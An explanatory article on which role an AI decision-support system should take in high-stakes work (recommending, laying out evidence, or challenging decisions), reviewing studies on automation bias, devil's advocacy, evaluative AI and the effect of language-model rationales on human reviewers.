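# Assigning AI systems to recommend or to challenge decisions in high-stakes work

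## The roles an AI can take in a decision, and why organisations assign someone to object

AI decision support is software that takes in the facts of a case, such as a patient's record or a loan application, and helps a person decide what to do. Hospitals, banks, courts and company boards use it. Most of these systems recommend the answer that the model scores highest, and a person accepts or rejects it. An AI can also do other jobs that human advisers do, such as laying out the arguments on each side or arguing against a plan that a colleague has drafted. An organisation that uses AI in a high-stakes decision therefore has to choose a role for it, and the choice affects which mistakes people make.

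### One discharge, four roles

An emergency physician is about to send home a 58-year-old man with chest pain. His electrocardiogram looks normal, as does his first blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the physician has written "muscle strain" in the notes. But the nurse drew the blood only an hour after the pain began, and troponin can take several hours to rise. An AI system with access to the record could take at least four roles in this decision.

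| Role | What the physician sees | When the AI intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | "Keep the patient and repeat the troponin test", with or without reasons | On every case |
| Analyser | The evidence for and against each option (discharge, retest, admit), with none marked as preferred | On every case |
| Devil's advocate | The case against discharge, because discharge is what the physician proposed | On every case, including those where the model itself favours discharge |
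| Safety net | A warning that the blood sample came too early to rule out a heart attack | Only when the model finds a likely error in a decision already made |

The devil's advocate and the safety net are both challengers, which are AIs that look for reasons why a decision proposed by a person or another AI may be wrong. For this patient, they would produce much the same text. The next patient is a 19-year-old who bruised a rib playing football. The safety net raises no objection to sending this patient home, but the devil's advocate still argues against it. That objection is a false challenge, an objection to a correct decision. If five discharges in a hundred are mistakes, a devil's advocate raises 95 false challenges, because its role is to object to every discharge.

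Real interfaces combine these roles. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a recommender, an analyser and a devil's advocate in an experiment where people sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics. The analyser gave evidence on all three categories but highlighted the two that the model rated most likely, which amounts to a partial recommendation. The devil's advocate criticised the person's choice and then marked the best alternative, so it did slightly more than object. The paper also lists other roles that human advisers play, including the "affirmation provider", who tells a nervous decision-maker that the choice is right. Ma, Zhang and colleagues left that role out because they thought agreement alone was unlikely to improve decisions.

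### Two biases and two error rates

The usual complaint against recommenders is that people stop thinking once they have an answer in front of them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching and checking for oneself. A person may follow wrong advice despite available contrary evidence, or may miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A recommender makes the first error more likely, while a safety net makes the second more likely, because a physician who is used to its warnings can come to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives none.

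Anchoring is a related effect, in which a first figure or answer pulls later judgements towards it even when people try to correct for it. In the classic demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. They had no reason to think the number was relevant. An AI's recommendation deserves far more attention, and so makes a stronger anchor.

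*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. It suggests that some members anchor on the AI's recommendation, while others go along with the rest of the group or want to avoid conflict.

To compare roles one needs a measure of all this, and Ma and colleagues use a pair of ratios that other researchers in the field share:

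Over-reliance = wrong final decisions on cases with wrong AI advice ÷ all cases with wrong AI advice

Under-reliance = wrong final decisions on cases with right AI advice ÷ all cases with right AI advice

Suppose a physician decides 20 cases with an AI that is right on 13 and wrong on 7, an accuracy of 65 per cent. The physician makes the wrong decision on 3 of the 7 cases where the AI is wrong, so over-reliance is 3/7, or 43 per cent. The physician also makes the wrong decision on 2 of the 13 cases where the AI is right, so under-reliance is 2/13, or 15 per cent. With five errors in 20 cases, the physician's accuracy is 75 per cent, ten percentage points higher than the AI's alone.

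The two ratios combine into the overall error rate once they are weighted by how often the AI is right. Writing *a* for the AI's accuracy:

Error rate = (1 − *a*) × over-reliance + *a* × under-reliance

If the AI in the same example were right on 18 of the 20 cases and the physician's two ratios stayed the same, the expected number of errors would fall from 5 to about 3.6, for an accuracy of 82 per cent. That is now worse than the 90 per cent the AI would have scored by itself, and most of the remaining errors come from good advice that the physician turned down. The formula also shows how much a method that makes people more sceptical must reduce over-reliance to make up for any under-reliance it adds. Each extra percentage point of under-reliance cancels the benefit of cutting over-reliance by about 1.9 points with the 65 per cent AI, and by nine points with the 90 per cent AI. Whether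 a challenger is worth having therefore depends heavily on how good the advice is.

A physician who ignores the AI and makes the same mistake unaided still adds to the "over-reliance" ratio, because that ratio counts only wrong final answers. To isolate the AI's influence, Ma and colleagues also report a switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the person switched to its answer. This requires recording the person's first judgement. When an AI is right on 18 cases out of 20, each participant's over-reliance score rests on two cases and can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so firm conclusions require many participants.

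### Why groups appoint someone to object

Organisations assigned people to object long before computers existed. In 1587 the Catholic Church set up a practice in which a devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, claiming for instance that the reported miracles were frauds. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Church later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa's sainthood. Hitchens had publicly called her a fraud and sincerely believed it. The Church heard him out and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

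The modern case for appointing an objector comes mainly from Irving Janis, a psychologist who studied how close-knit groups of American officials reached disastrous decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He called the pattern groupthink. The thesis *Looking for groupthink* quotes the 1972 definition of it as a "deterioration of mental efficiency, reality testing, and moral judgment" that comes from pressure inside the group. Its symptoms include a shared illusion of invulnerability and joint efforts to explain away warnings. Members keep their doubts private, and their colleagues take the silence for agreement. An appointed objector is supposed to prevent this, since someone whose job is to disagree should face less disapproval for it. However, Janis relied on historical cases, mainly decisions already notorious for having gone wrong. Such cases can suggest how groupthink works, but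 they can't show how often close-knit groups decide well or whether an objector would have changed the outcome.

Management researchers had already begun to try the idea in companies. In 1969 Richard Mason published a field study of a firm whose top executives had split into two camps with almost entirely opposed views of the business. Mason took the firm's ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that every item could support either camp's plan. The executives were disagreeing about assumptions, though they had thought the dispute was about the figures. Mason presented both sides in a structured debate, and the executives then used it to write a new plan. This method became known as dialectical inquiry. A group debates a plan and a counterplan built on opposing assumptions, then writes a final plan that draws on both. Mason's study had no comparison company.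 It also organised a disagreement that already existed rather than creating one, and later experiments suggest that this difference matters.

Devil's advocacy requires only that someone criticise the plan, not that they propose a rival. Its main champions, the management researchers Richard Cosier and Charles Schwenk, argued that a critique makes the planner re-examine the data, whereas a counterplan encourages the planner to pick a side. In an experiment that Cosier and colleagues reported in 1978, 108 business students ran a simulated shop with two products, setting price, product mix, advertising and promotion over eight rounds. Some received an expert's plan, some a plan with a critique, some a plan with a counterplan, and some no plan. Students who had the critique made more profit than those who had the plan alone or the counterplan in all three simulated markets, but they beat the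 students with no plan in only two. In a companion study, 84 MBA students made forecasts using either conflicting or agreeing advice. They found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not make their forecasts significantly more accurate, which is a reason not to judge a challenger by how much people like it.

Mason and his collaborator Ian Mitroff reasonably objected that students reading two sheets of paper were not engaged in dialectical inquiry, since nobody debated anything. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people read the material affected the results, and they called the earlier findings equivocal. Still, the pooled evidence tends to favour some kind of criticism. Schwenk combined the devil's advocate experiments in 1990, and De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise the finding that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements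 than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise describe both methods as improvements on taking an expert's plan without any conflict.

### The 1986 comparison and its successors

People most often cite the experiment David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published in 1986, because it used real discussion. They gave groups of MBA students a business case to analyse and assigned each group one of three procedures. In the dialectical inquiry groups, one half wrote recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The other half built a counterplan on opposing assumptions, and the two halves debated until they could agree. In the devil's advocacy groups, the second half only criticised the first half's work, and the first half revised it in response. The consensus groups discussed the case with no assigned opposition.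 Management academics then rated the quality of each group's recommendations and of the assumptions it had identified.

Both conflict procedures produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry surfaced assumptions better than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups reported more satisfaction, more acceptance of the decision and more desire to keep working together. This matters more in a hospital department or on a management board than in a seminar, because the people who make the decision also have to carry it out and continue working together.

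To find where the gain came from, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used the same design but compared each group's product with what its members could do alone. Groups that used either conflict method beat both the average of their members and their best single member. Consensus groups did neither significantly. Structured opposition therefore seems to do more than ensure that the most capable member's view prevails. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, then ran a longer study with fast-rising middle managers instead of students. Both methods again led to higher quality but lower acceptance than consensus.

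Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of the written case, and got different results. Sixteen groups of four students played over a semester, and eight groups of four managers played for a day. Dialectical inquiry groups invested more in plant and in research and development, which the researchers interpreted as better long-term planning. Participants preferred both conflict methods to consensus, reversing the earlier satisfaction result, and many found the debate exhilarating. These findings call for caution because each of the four conditions had only four student groups and two manager groups, and a larger research budget does not show that a company is better run. Still, the study's suggestion that people mind conflict less when they play for several rounds is plausible.

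Robertson (2002), in *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, found no significant difference between dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and unstructured discussion in decision quality, either of two kinds of conflict, or commitment to the decision. The experiment put 72 undergraduates into 12 groups of six, with four groups per method. With so few groups, it had a good chance of detecting a difference between two methods only if that difference exceeded two standard deviations, so the null result is weak evidence against either conflict method. Studies also disagree about which of the two conflict methods works better. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions in the 1986 study, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions and took more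 time in 25 groups working on a planning task.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed the 52 studies that followed Mason's and found that laboratory experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The difference may depend partly on whether people take an active part or only read what others have written. Fjermestad also notes that managers with authority take part in the field studies but not the experiments. Conviction seems at least as likely to matter, since executives in a divided company believe in their rival plans, unlike students who have been given a counterplan.

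### The premortem

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts decide, proposed a method that doesn't rely on a lone objector. In a premortem, which Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, the project leader tells the team, before work starts, to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. The leader then collects one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out, and the team uses the reasons to repair the plan. For the chest-pain patient, the team would imagine that an ambulance has brought him back the next morning with a heart attack, and ask what they had missed.

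The change of tense helps make objecting socially easier. Saying "this plan will fail" criticises colleagues, but once everyone has agreed to imagine that the plan failed, explaining why is just part of the exercise, and doing it well looks clever. No one stands out for objecting, because every member does it.

Klein based the premortem on an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, and put the gain at 30 per cent. People who had to explain an event as though it had certainly happened gave more reasons than people who explained one that might happen. The certainty seems to have mattered more than looking back from the future. But giving more reasons does not necessarily lead to a better decision, and the evidence for premortems is weaker than the evidence for devil's advocacy, where experimenters have at least measured profits and had judges rate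 the plans.

Nemeth distrusts most role-play but approves of something close to a premortem. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an exercise in which people spend several days writing pages on why a decision is wrong, then defend their case under questioning. Nemeth calls it "like a clone of authentic dissent". The effort seems to make the difference, since ten minutes of pretending would take almost none.

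### Objectors who do not mean it

Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before testing them in two experiments, both published in 2001. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and typed to one another about a personal injury case. They had to agree on compensation, choosing among eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Pretesting had shown that everybody would start low, and every participant did start below $150,000. The messages each participant then read were scripted. Two of the other three people always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well or argued for high compensation, using the same words whether arguing out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

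Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what others had written, and these were balanced between the two sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the position they already held.

The second experiment tested whether the devil's advocate was less effective because the group did not know what they really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds. The dissenter, a scripted accomplice of the experimenter, appeared in four versions: a sincere dissenter, a devil's advocate whose own view nobody knew, a devil's advocate known to disagree with the assigned position, and a devil's advocate known to hold it. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led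 people to more solutions and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did not differ from each other on any measure, so an objection lost its effect once the experimenter had asked for it, even when everyone knew that the person making it believed it.

Nemeth's team counted thoughts and solutions, so the results do not show that assigned objectors are less persuasive, as is sometimes reported. Neither experiment had a correct answer to score decisions against. Despite some tension, the results do not contradict the management studies, because the comparisons differ. Schweiger and colleagues found that a devil's advocate worked better than no organised dissent, while in Spirituality & Health's account of the Nemeth experiments, a devil's advocate did worse than a real dissenter. An organisation without a real dissenter might still be right to appoint a devil's advocate.

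*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members privately favoured the same option, and in others one member favoured a different option from the other two. Both kinds of group were tested with and without a devil's advocate. The study measured whether groups mostly asked for information that supported their favoured option. Genuine disagreement did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did. The researchers traced part of this effect to confidence, since a group with a real dissenter is less sure of itself and so has a reason to look at the other side.

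In a later study from the same circle, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision with four candidates. They divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without pooling what all three members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did so more often, even when every member's starting preference was wrong. Disagreement helped because people discussed the case more intensely and with less bias, so a dissenter can be useful even when wrong.

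There is also evidence that the two kinds of dissent can work together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a losing course, by having groups of three divide money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Escalation fell when group members had disagreed from the start and the group also used a devil's advocate. A formal role may help people express disagreements they already have. That would fit Mason's company, with its two camps of executives, better than a group whose members all agree.

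### An objector with nothing to lose

Assigning a person to object also has drawbacks. Chiang and colleagues cite research in which people who played devil's advocate felt their belonging and self-esteem threatened, and they note that people argue badly for positions they do not hold. They propose that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could avoid both problems. A model has no career or working relationships to protect, so it can object to someone as senior as the head of surgery, repeatedly and at any hour.

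This is a good argument about the objector but a weaker one about the other people involved, because someone still has to take up the objection. If the AI questions a consultant's discharge decision and a junior doctor agrees with the AI, the junior doctor is the one who has contradicted the consultant. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) hoped that an AI devil's advocate would make such people feel safer to speak. They studied 12 groups, each with one junior member and three seniors, and found no significant change in scores for psychological safety.

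The proposal is more doubtful on sincerity. Chiang and colleagues write that a model instructed to take the role can present "genuine opposing viewpoints". But in Nemeth's second experiment, instructing someone to object spoiled the effect, even when the objector was known to agree with the objection. A hospital cannot settle whether a language model believes anything, and probably does not need to. The physician can ask the simpler question of whether the model would have raised the same objection for any patient.

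Suppose that 50 of 1,000 planned discharges are mistakes. A devil's advocate objects to all 1,000, so a discharge it has objected to still has a 5 per cent chance of being a mistake. The physician learns nothing from the fact of the objection and can be persuaded only by its content. Now suppose that a safety net catches 30 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly objects to 38 of the 950 sound discharges. Of its 68 objections, 30 are right, so a discharge it has objected to has a 44 per cent chance of being a mistake. That gives the physician good reason to stop and look even before reading the explanation. A sincere dissenter's objection is informative in the same way, because colleagues know that the dissenter would not have objected without disagreeing.

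Information alone cannot explain the effect of dissent. In Nemeth's experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate who believed the position they argued had the same information as those who faced a sincere dissenter, but still thought less widely. Nemeth's explanation is that people stop engaging because there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is playing a part. Those experiments did not involve machines, and people may hold an AI to a different standard. They might not expect sincerity from software and so judge the argument on its merits, or they might dismiss the AI sooner once they notice that it objects to everything.

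## Choosing between recommending, analysing and challenging

Only a few experiments have compared an AI devil's advocate with a recommender and an analyser on the same task. Together with some related studies, they suggest that the best role depends largely on how often the AI is right.

### One task, three roles

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They recruited 140 people online, who each sorted 20 short news items into categories. Participants answered on their own, saw the AI's contribution, and then gave a final answer. The AI highlighted words that counted for or against a category but did not write arguments, and only the recommender named the category it rated most likely.

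The researchers built two versions of the AI. One used BERT, an early language model, and got 18 of the 20 items right (90 per cent). The other used a simpler statistical method and got 13 right (65 per cent). People working alone scored about 80 per cent in pilot tests, so the BERT version was more accurate than its users and the other version was less accurate. Participants knew how accurate their AI was.

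| | AI right on 90% of items | AI right on 65% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender beat both other roles | Analyser scored highest, but its lead was significant only against the devil's advocate |
| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Lower with the analyser and the devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |

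The devil's advocate never produced the highest accuracy. It protected people from some of the model's mistakes, but it also argued against right answers that the person and the model shared, which probably explains the extra under-reliance. Participants were reluctant to keep working with it whichever AI they had. With the weak AI, the analyser reduced over-reliance without adding under-reliance, perhaps because a wrong prediction does less harm when people don't see it stated outright.

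Each of the six combinations had only a little over 20 participants, the task needed no expertise, and the reward for sorting well was a one-dollar bonus. The over-reliance results for the strong AI come from only two items. The weak-AI result doesn't show that analysing beats recommending, because the difference was not significant. The case for letting a strong AI recommend is firmer, and it matches what we would expect from the arithmetic of the two ratios.

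### Evaluative AI and the weight of evidence

The computer scientist Miller (2023) makes the main argument for the analyser role in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, which asks readers to imagine two friends. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the person is thinking of doing and gives the evidence for and against that option and any alternative the person raises, but never says what to do. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred Bluster. Yet most decision-support software works like Bluster. Miller calls the alternative evaluative AI, meaning software that gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering instead of recommending one.

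The argument rests on how experts make decisions. Gary Klein, who devised the premortem, and his colleagues found that experienced people use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then look for evidence on each. The good ones also look for evidence against the option they favour. A recommendation interrupts this process. A physician who reads "discharge", followed by the model's reasons, has to assess the model's reasoning instead of working out what is wrong with the patient. Miller thinks people in this position tend either to fixate on the recommendation or to dismiss it, and that explanations help little because people often barely engage with them.

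Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. That would cover a board weighing an acquisition, but not a fraud team clearing thousands of alerts a day. The show of hands is weak support, since nobody in the audience had done the extra work that Prudence requires.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a working version using the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly one fact supports or undermines a hypothesis:

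Weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h)]

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *e* is the fact, and P(e | h) is the probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the fact makes no difference. The weight equals the change in the log odds of the hypothesis once the fact is known, so a person can add the weights of several facts.

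Invented figures for the man with chest pain show why the timing of a blood test matters. In this example, one in ten such patients is having a heart attack (odds of 1 to 9). A blood sample drawn an hour after the pain begins is normal in 40 per cent of patients who are having a heart attack and 95 per cent of those who are not. The weight of a normal result is the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.95, or −0.87, which lowers the chance of a heart attack from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Six hours after the pain begins, only 2 per cent of patients having a heart attack would still have a normal result, so the weight would be −3.86 and the chance would fall to 0.2 per cent. An analyser that displayed these weights would make clear how little a normal early sample does to rule out a heart attack.

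Suppose the pain also spread to his left arm, which 40 per cent of heart attack patients report, compared with 20 per cent of the others. That adds log 2, or +0.69, which brings the total weight with the early blood test to −0.17 and the chance of a heart attack back up to 8.6 per cent.

Adding weights in this way assumes that the facts are independent of one another once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Arm pain and jaw pain often occur together, so adding both weights would partly count the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues used a model that makes this assumption. They suggest that the decision-maker should discount evidence that has a high weight but no real bearing on the case, such as dense hair in a photograph of a suspicious mole.

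### What happened when people used it

Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. A third saw the evidence behind the AI's prediction but not the prediction itself. The researchers picked the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

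| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |
| Evidence behind a hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% |

Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence for all three prices cut over-reliance by about 21 points but raised under-reliance by about 7. It took no longer and gave the best Brier score (0.27, against 0.29 with the prediction). The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from what happened, so lower is better. The group with the hidden prediction did badly on under-reliance because many people could not tell what the evidence supported and relied on their own impressions instead.

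When an AI is wrong half the time, any alternative to following it looks good. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the two ratios stay the same as the AI improves. The 21 points gained on wrong advice and the 7 points lost on right advice would then cancel out at an accuracy of about 76 per cent. Above that, the plain recommendation would produce fewer errors.

Withholding a recommendation does not protect people from misleading evidence, because evidence that all points one way amounts to a recommendation. For one house, everything the model displayed pointed to a medium price. Every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

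*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI in a separate test. In the preregistered experiment, 375 participants in Germany read 20 facts about each of four real people and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. Average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.173 with a recommendation alone, 0.185 with evidence alone, 0.200 with no AI, 0.201 with a recommendation and evidence, and 0.230 with evaluative AI. Answering "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25. The differences between the groups were not significant, so the ranking may be due to chance, but it does not support Miller's proposal.

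There are reasons not to read this as a refutation. People in the evaluative AI group had to press a button to see the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 did so for all four individuals. The group that saw the evidence automatically was closer to what Le and colleagues tested, and it scored better. The model was also right in about 75 per cent of cases, which is almost exactly the accuracy at which the figures from the house-price experiment would predict no difference.

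In another of Kornowicz's results, people using evaluative AI seem to have handed part of the work to it, although Miller hoped that withholding the answer would keep them reasoning for themselves. When they described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 for people with no AI.

All these systems displayed words or bar charts, sometimes with a short text. A language model can write out the arguments, which Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. European Union law requires social media platforms to let users report illegal posts, and users have to say why a post is illegal. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany went through a simulated feed containing two illegal posts and chose the provision of law that each one broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested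 provision with a reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. The AI help was right about one post and wrong about the other.

When the AI was wrong, 74 per cent of those who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision, against 46 per cent of those who saw a single suggestion. This gap appeared even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger arguments in both versions. The advantage was much smaller when the wrong suggestion had nothing to do with the post, since people could see the mistake for themselves. When the AI was right, those who saw a single suggestion did slightly better, at 87 per cent against 82, and decided about half a minute faster. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

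The same correction puts the break-even accuracy at about 86 per cent, but this estimate is very uncertain. The five-point difference on right advice was not statistically significant, and with 150 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly range from 13 points in favour of the single suggestion to 4 points against it. The break-even accuracy would be 68 per cent if the difference were 13 points, and if it were zero, arguments on both sides would work better than the single suggestion with any AI that ever made mistakes.

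### Decisions against the clock

Miller's proposal leaves out decisions that nobody has time to explore, which are common in emergency medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians who treat injured patients. Each listened to reports on 12 simulated injured children and had about two minutes per child to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. For some children, the clinicians had no AI. For others, a screen gathered the vital signs and examination findings as the report went on, and for the rest, it also gave a risk estimate and recommendations at the end. Three in four recommendations were correct.

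The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both the findings and the recommendations as with no AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With the findings alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could easily be chance. Most clinicians preferred having the recommendations to having no AI, and one physician valued even a wrong recommendation because "it forces me to stop and think". The recommendations did no obvious harm in this setting, although some were wrong.

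The direct comparison between the two displays was not significant, so it does not establish that the recommendations beat the findings alone. In about a third of the decisions, the clinician had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared. Among answers that clinicians settled while still listening to the report, 64 per cent were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in the cases with findings alone, although the two screens were identical up to that point. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from something other than the recommendations. The findings screen also did less than an analyser would, because it listed the team's observations without showing which decision each one supported.

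Pilots who have to divert to another airport face a similar problem. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, a doctoral dissertation (Zhang, 2025), reports a flight simulator experiment with 32 professional pilots. One version of the software recommended airports once an emergency began. Another gave hints about problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, a third did both, and a fourth only showed a table of airport data. In one scenario, the AI rated Hanover best because it did not account for heavy traffic there.

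Pilots who had only the recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than those who had only the table. The running hints led fewer pilots to choose Hanover than the recommendations did, but more than the table. Recommendations didn't save time compared with hints, because pilots spent the time they gained on checking them, except in one scenario where pilots had already used the hints to form a plan and the recommendation confirmed it. Zhang concludes that recommendations can help if they come late in the process. The experiment had about eight pilots per version and one scenario designed to make the AI fail, so it shows how a recommendation can mislead experts, but not how often this would happen.

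In one of Zhang's experiments, 47 lay people guessed professions from 50 short biographies with an AI's help. They over-relied on it more as they went along, whether they did all 50 in one sitting or over ten short sessions. A hospital that runs a two-week trial of a recommender may therefore see less over-reliance than it will have a year later.

### What written reasons do to people

Zhang found that a recommender's reasons helped people catch its mistakes when decisions were easy, but helped less as decisions got harder. In an experiment with 200 people, highlighting the words behind a recommendation reduced over-reliance in easy cases and tended to increase it in the hardest ones. High-stakes decisions are often hard, yet many organisations assume that giving reasons will help.

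Reasons written by a language model may be worse because they read so well. Wright (2026) reported in a trade press article, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, that such reasons had led evaluators to turn down promising proposals. The article was based on *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), which describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real entries to a global health challenge. They worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

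People who received AI recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than people who received none. The rationale made no difference on objective criteria. On subjective ones, where nobody can look up the answer, people followed a recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were swayed as much as volunteers. People who clicked around more before deciding were more likely to overrule the AI when it rejected an entry on objective grounds, which suggests that the rationale mostly influences people who don't investigate further.

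The versions of the study differ on whether the rationales made decisions worse. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper by the same team, covers 3,002 decisions and concludes that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than unaided screening, with rationales increasing compliance but not quality. The newer version, which Wright quotes, finds that only the bare recommendations improved decisions and that rationales substantially increased the number of wrongly rejected entries by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In both versions, rationales made people more compliant without making them more accurate. An entry counts as wrongly rejected if an expert panel would have let it through, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded.

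This matters for challengers too, because a rationale for rejecting a proposal is much the same text as a challenge to it, and a devil's advocate writes one for every proposal it sees. If fluent objections, sound or not, push people towards rejection, a committee with an AI devil's advocate could reject too many proposals. This is an inference, since Lane and colleagues did not test a challenger. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a framework for companies that develop new products, instead recommends having the AI make the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it, and withholding the AI's rationales during screening.

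An AI system can give people something to check without giving a rationale. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice*, spent 18 months following a Norwegian team whose AI estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team struggled to produce technical explanations that satisfied the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction, which the clinicians could compare with their own assessment of the child, won their trust instead. The study involved only nine infants and looked at trust, not accuracy, but it suggests that specialists may care less about the model's reasoning than about being able to compare its prediction with their own judgment.

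### A rule for choosing

The organisation should first measure how accurate the AI and its intended users are on the organisation's own cases. The AI should usually recommend a decision if it is clearly more accurate than they are, and usually lay out the evidence on each option if it is about as accurate or less so. In the experiments, recommending became the better choice somewhere between 75 and 90 per cent AI accuracy, but people's ability differed considerably across the tasks, so comparing the AI with its users is safer than relying on a fixed number.

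The cost of each kind of error can overturn that default. An analyser is the better choice when

(1 − *a*) × (cut in over-reliance) × (cost of following bad advice) > *a* × (rise in under-reliance) × (cost of refusing good advice)

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and the changes are relative to a recommender. The table below applies the figures from Sekwenz and colleagues, a cut of 28 points and a rise of 4.7, to 1,000 decisions. An organisation should replace them with its own.

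| AI accuracy | Errors the analyser prevents | Errors it adds | The analyser is worth it if following bad advice costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70 | 35 | half as much as refusing good advice |
| 90% | 28 | 42 | 1.5 times as much |
| 95% | 14 | 45 | 3.2 times as much |
| 99% | 3 | 47 | 17 times as much |

In the chest pain case, which mistake is worse depends on what the AI recommends. If it wrongly recommends discharge and the physician agrees, the patient may die at home. If it rightly recommends discharge and the physician refuses, the patient spends a few more hours in a bed and has another blood test. The first harm is far more than 17 times as great as the second, so the physician should see the evidence rather than just "discharge". If the AI recommends keeping the patient, wrongly rejecting its advice is the worse mistake, so a plain recommendation is better. But a hospital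 can't simply switch between the two displays, because physicians would soon learn that a screen with no recommendation means the AI would have recommended discharge.

Analysis only helps people who have time to read it. For a decision that takes two minutes, a short recommendation is more realistic, provided it arrives before the clinician has moved on. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, people spent an extra half-minute on the arguments, which is trivial when a decision takes a week.

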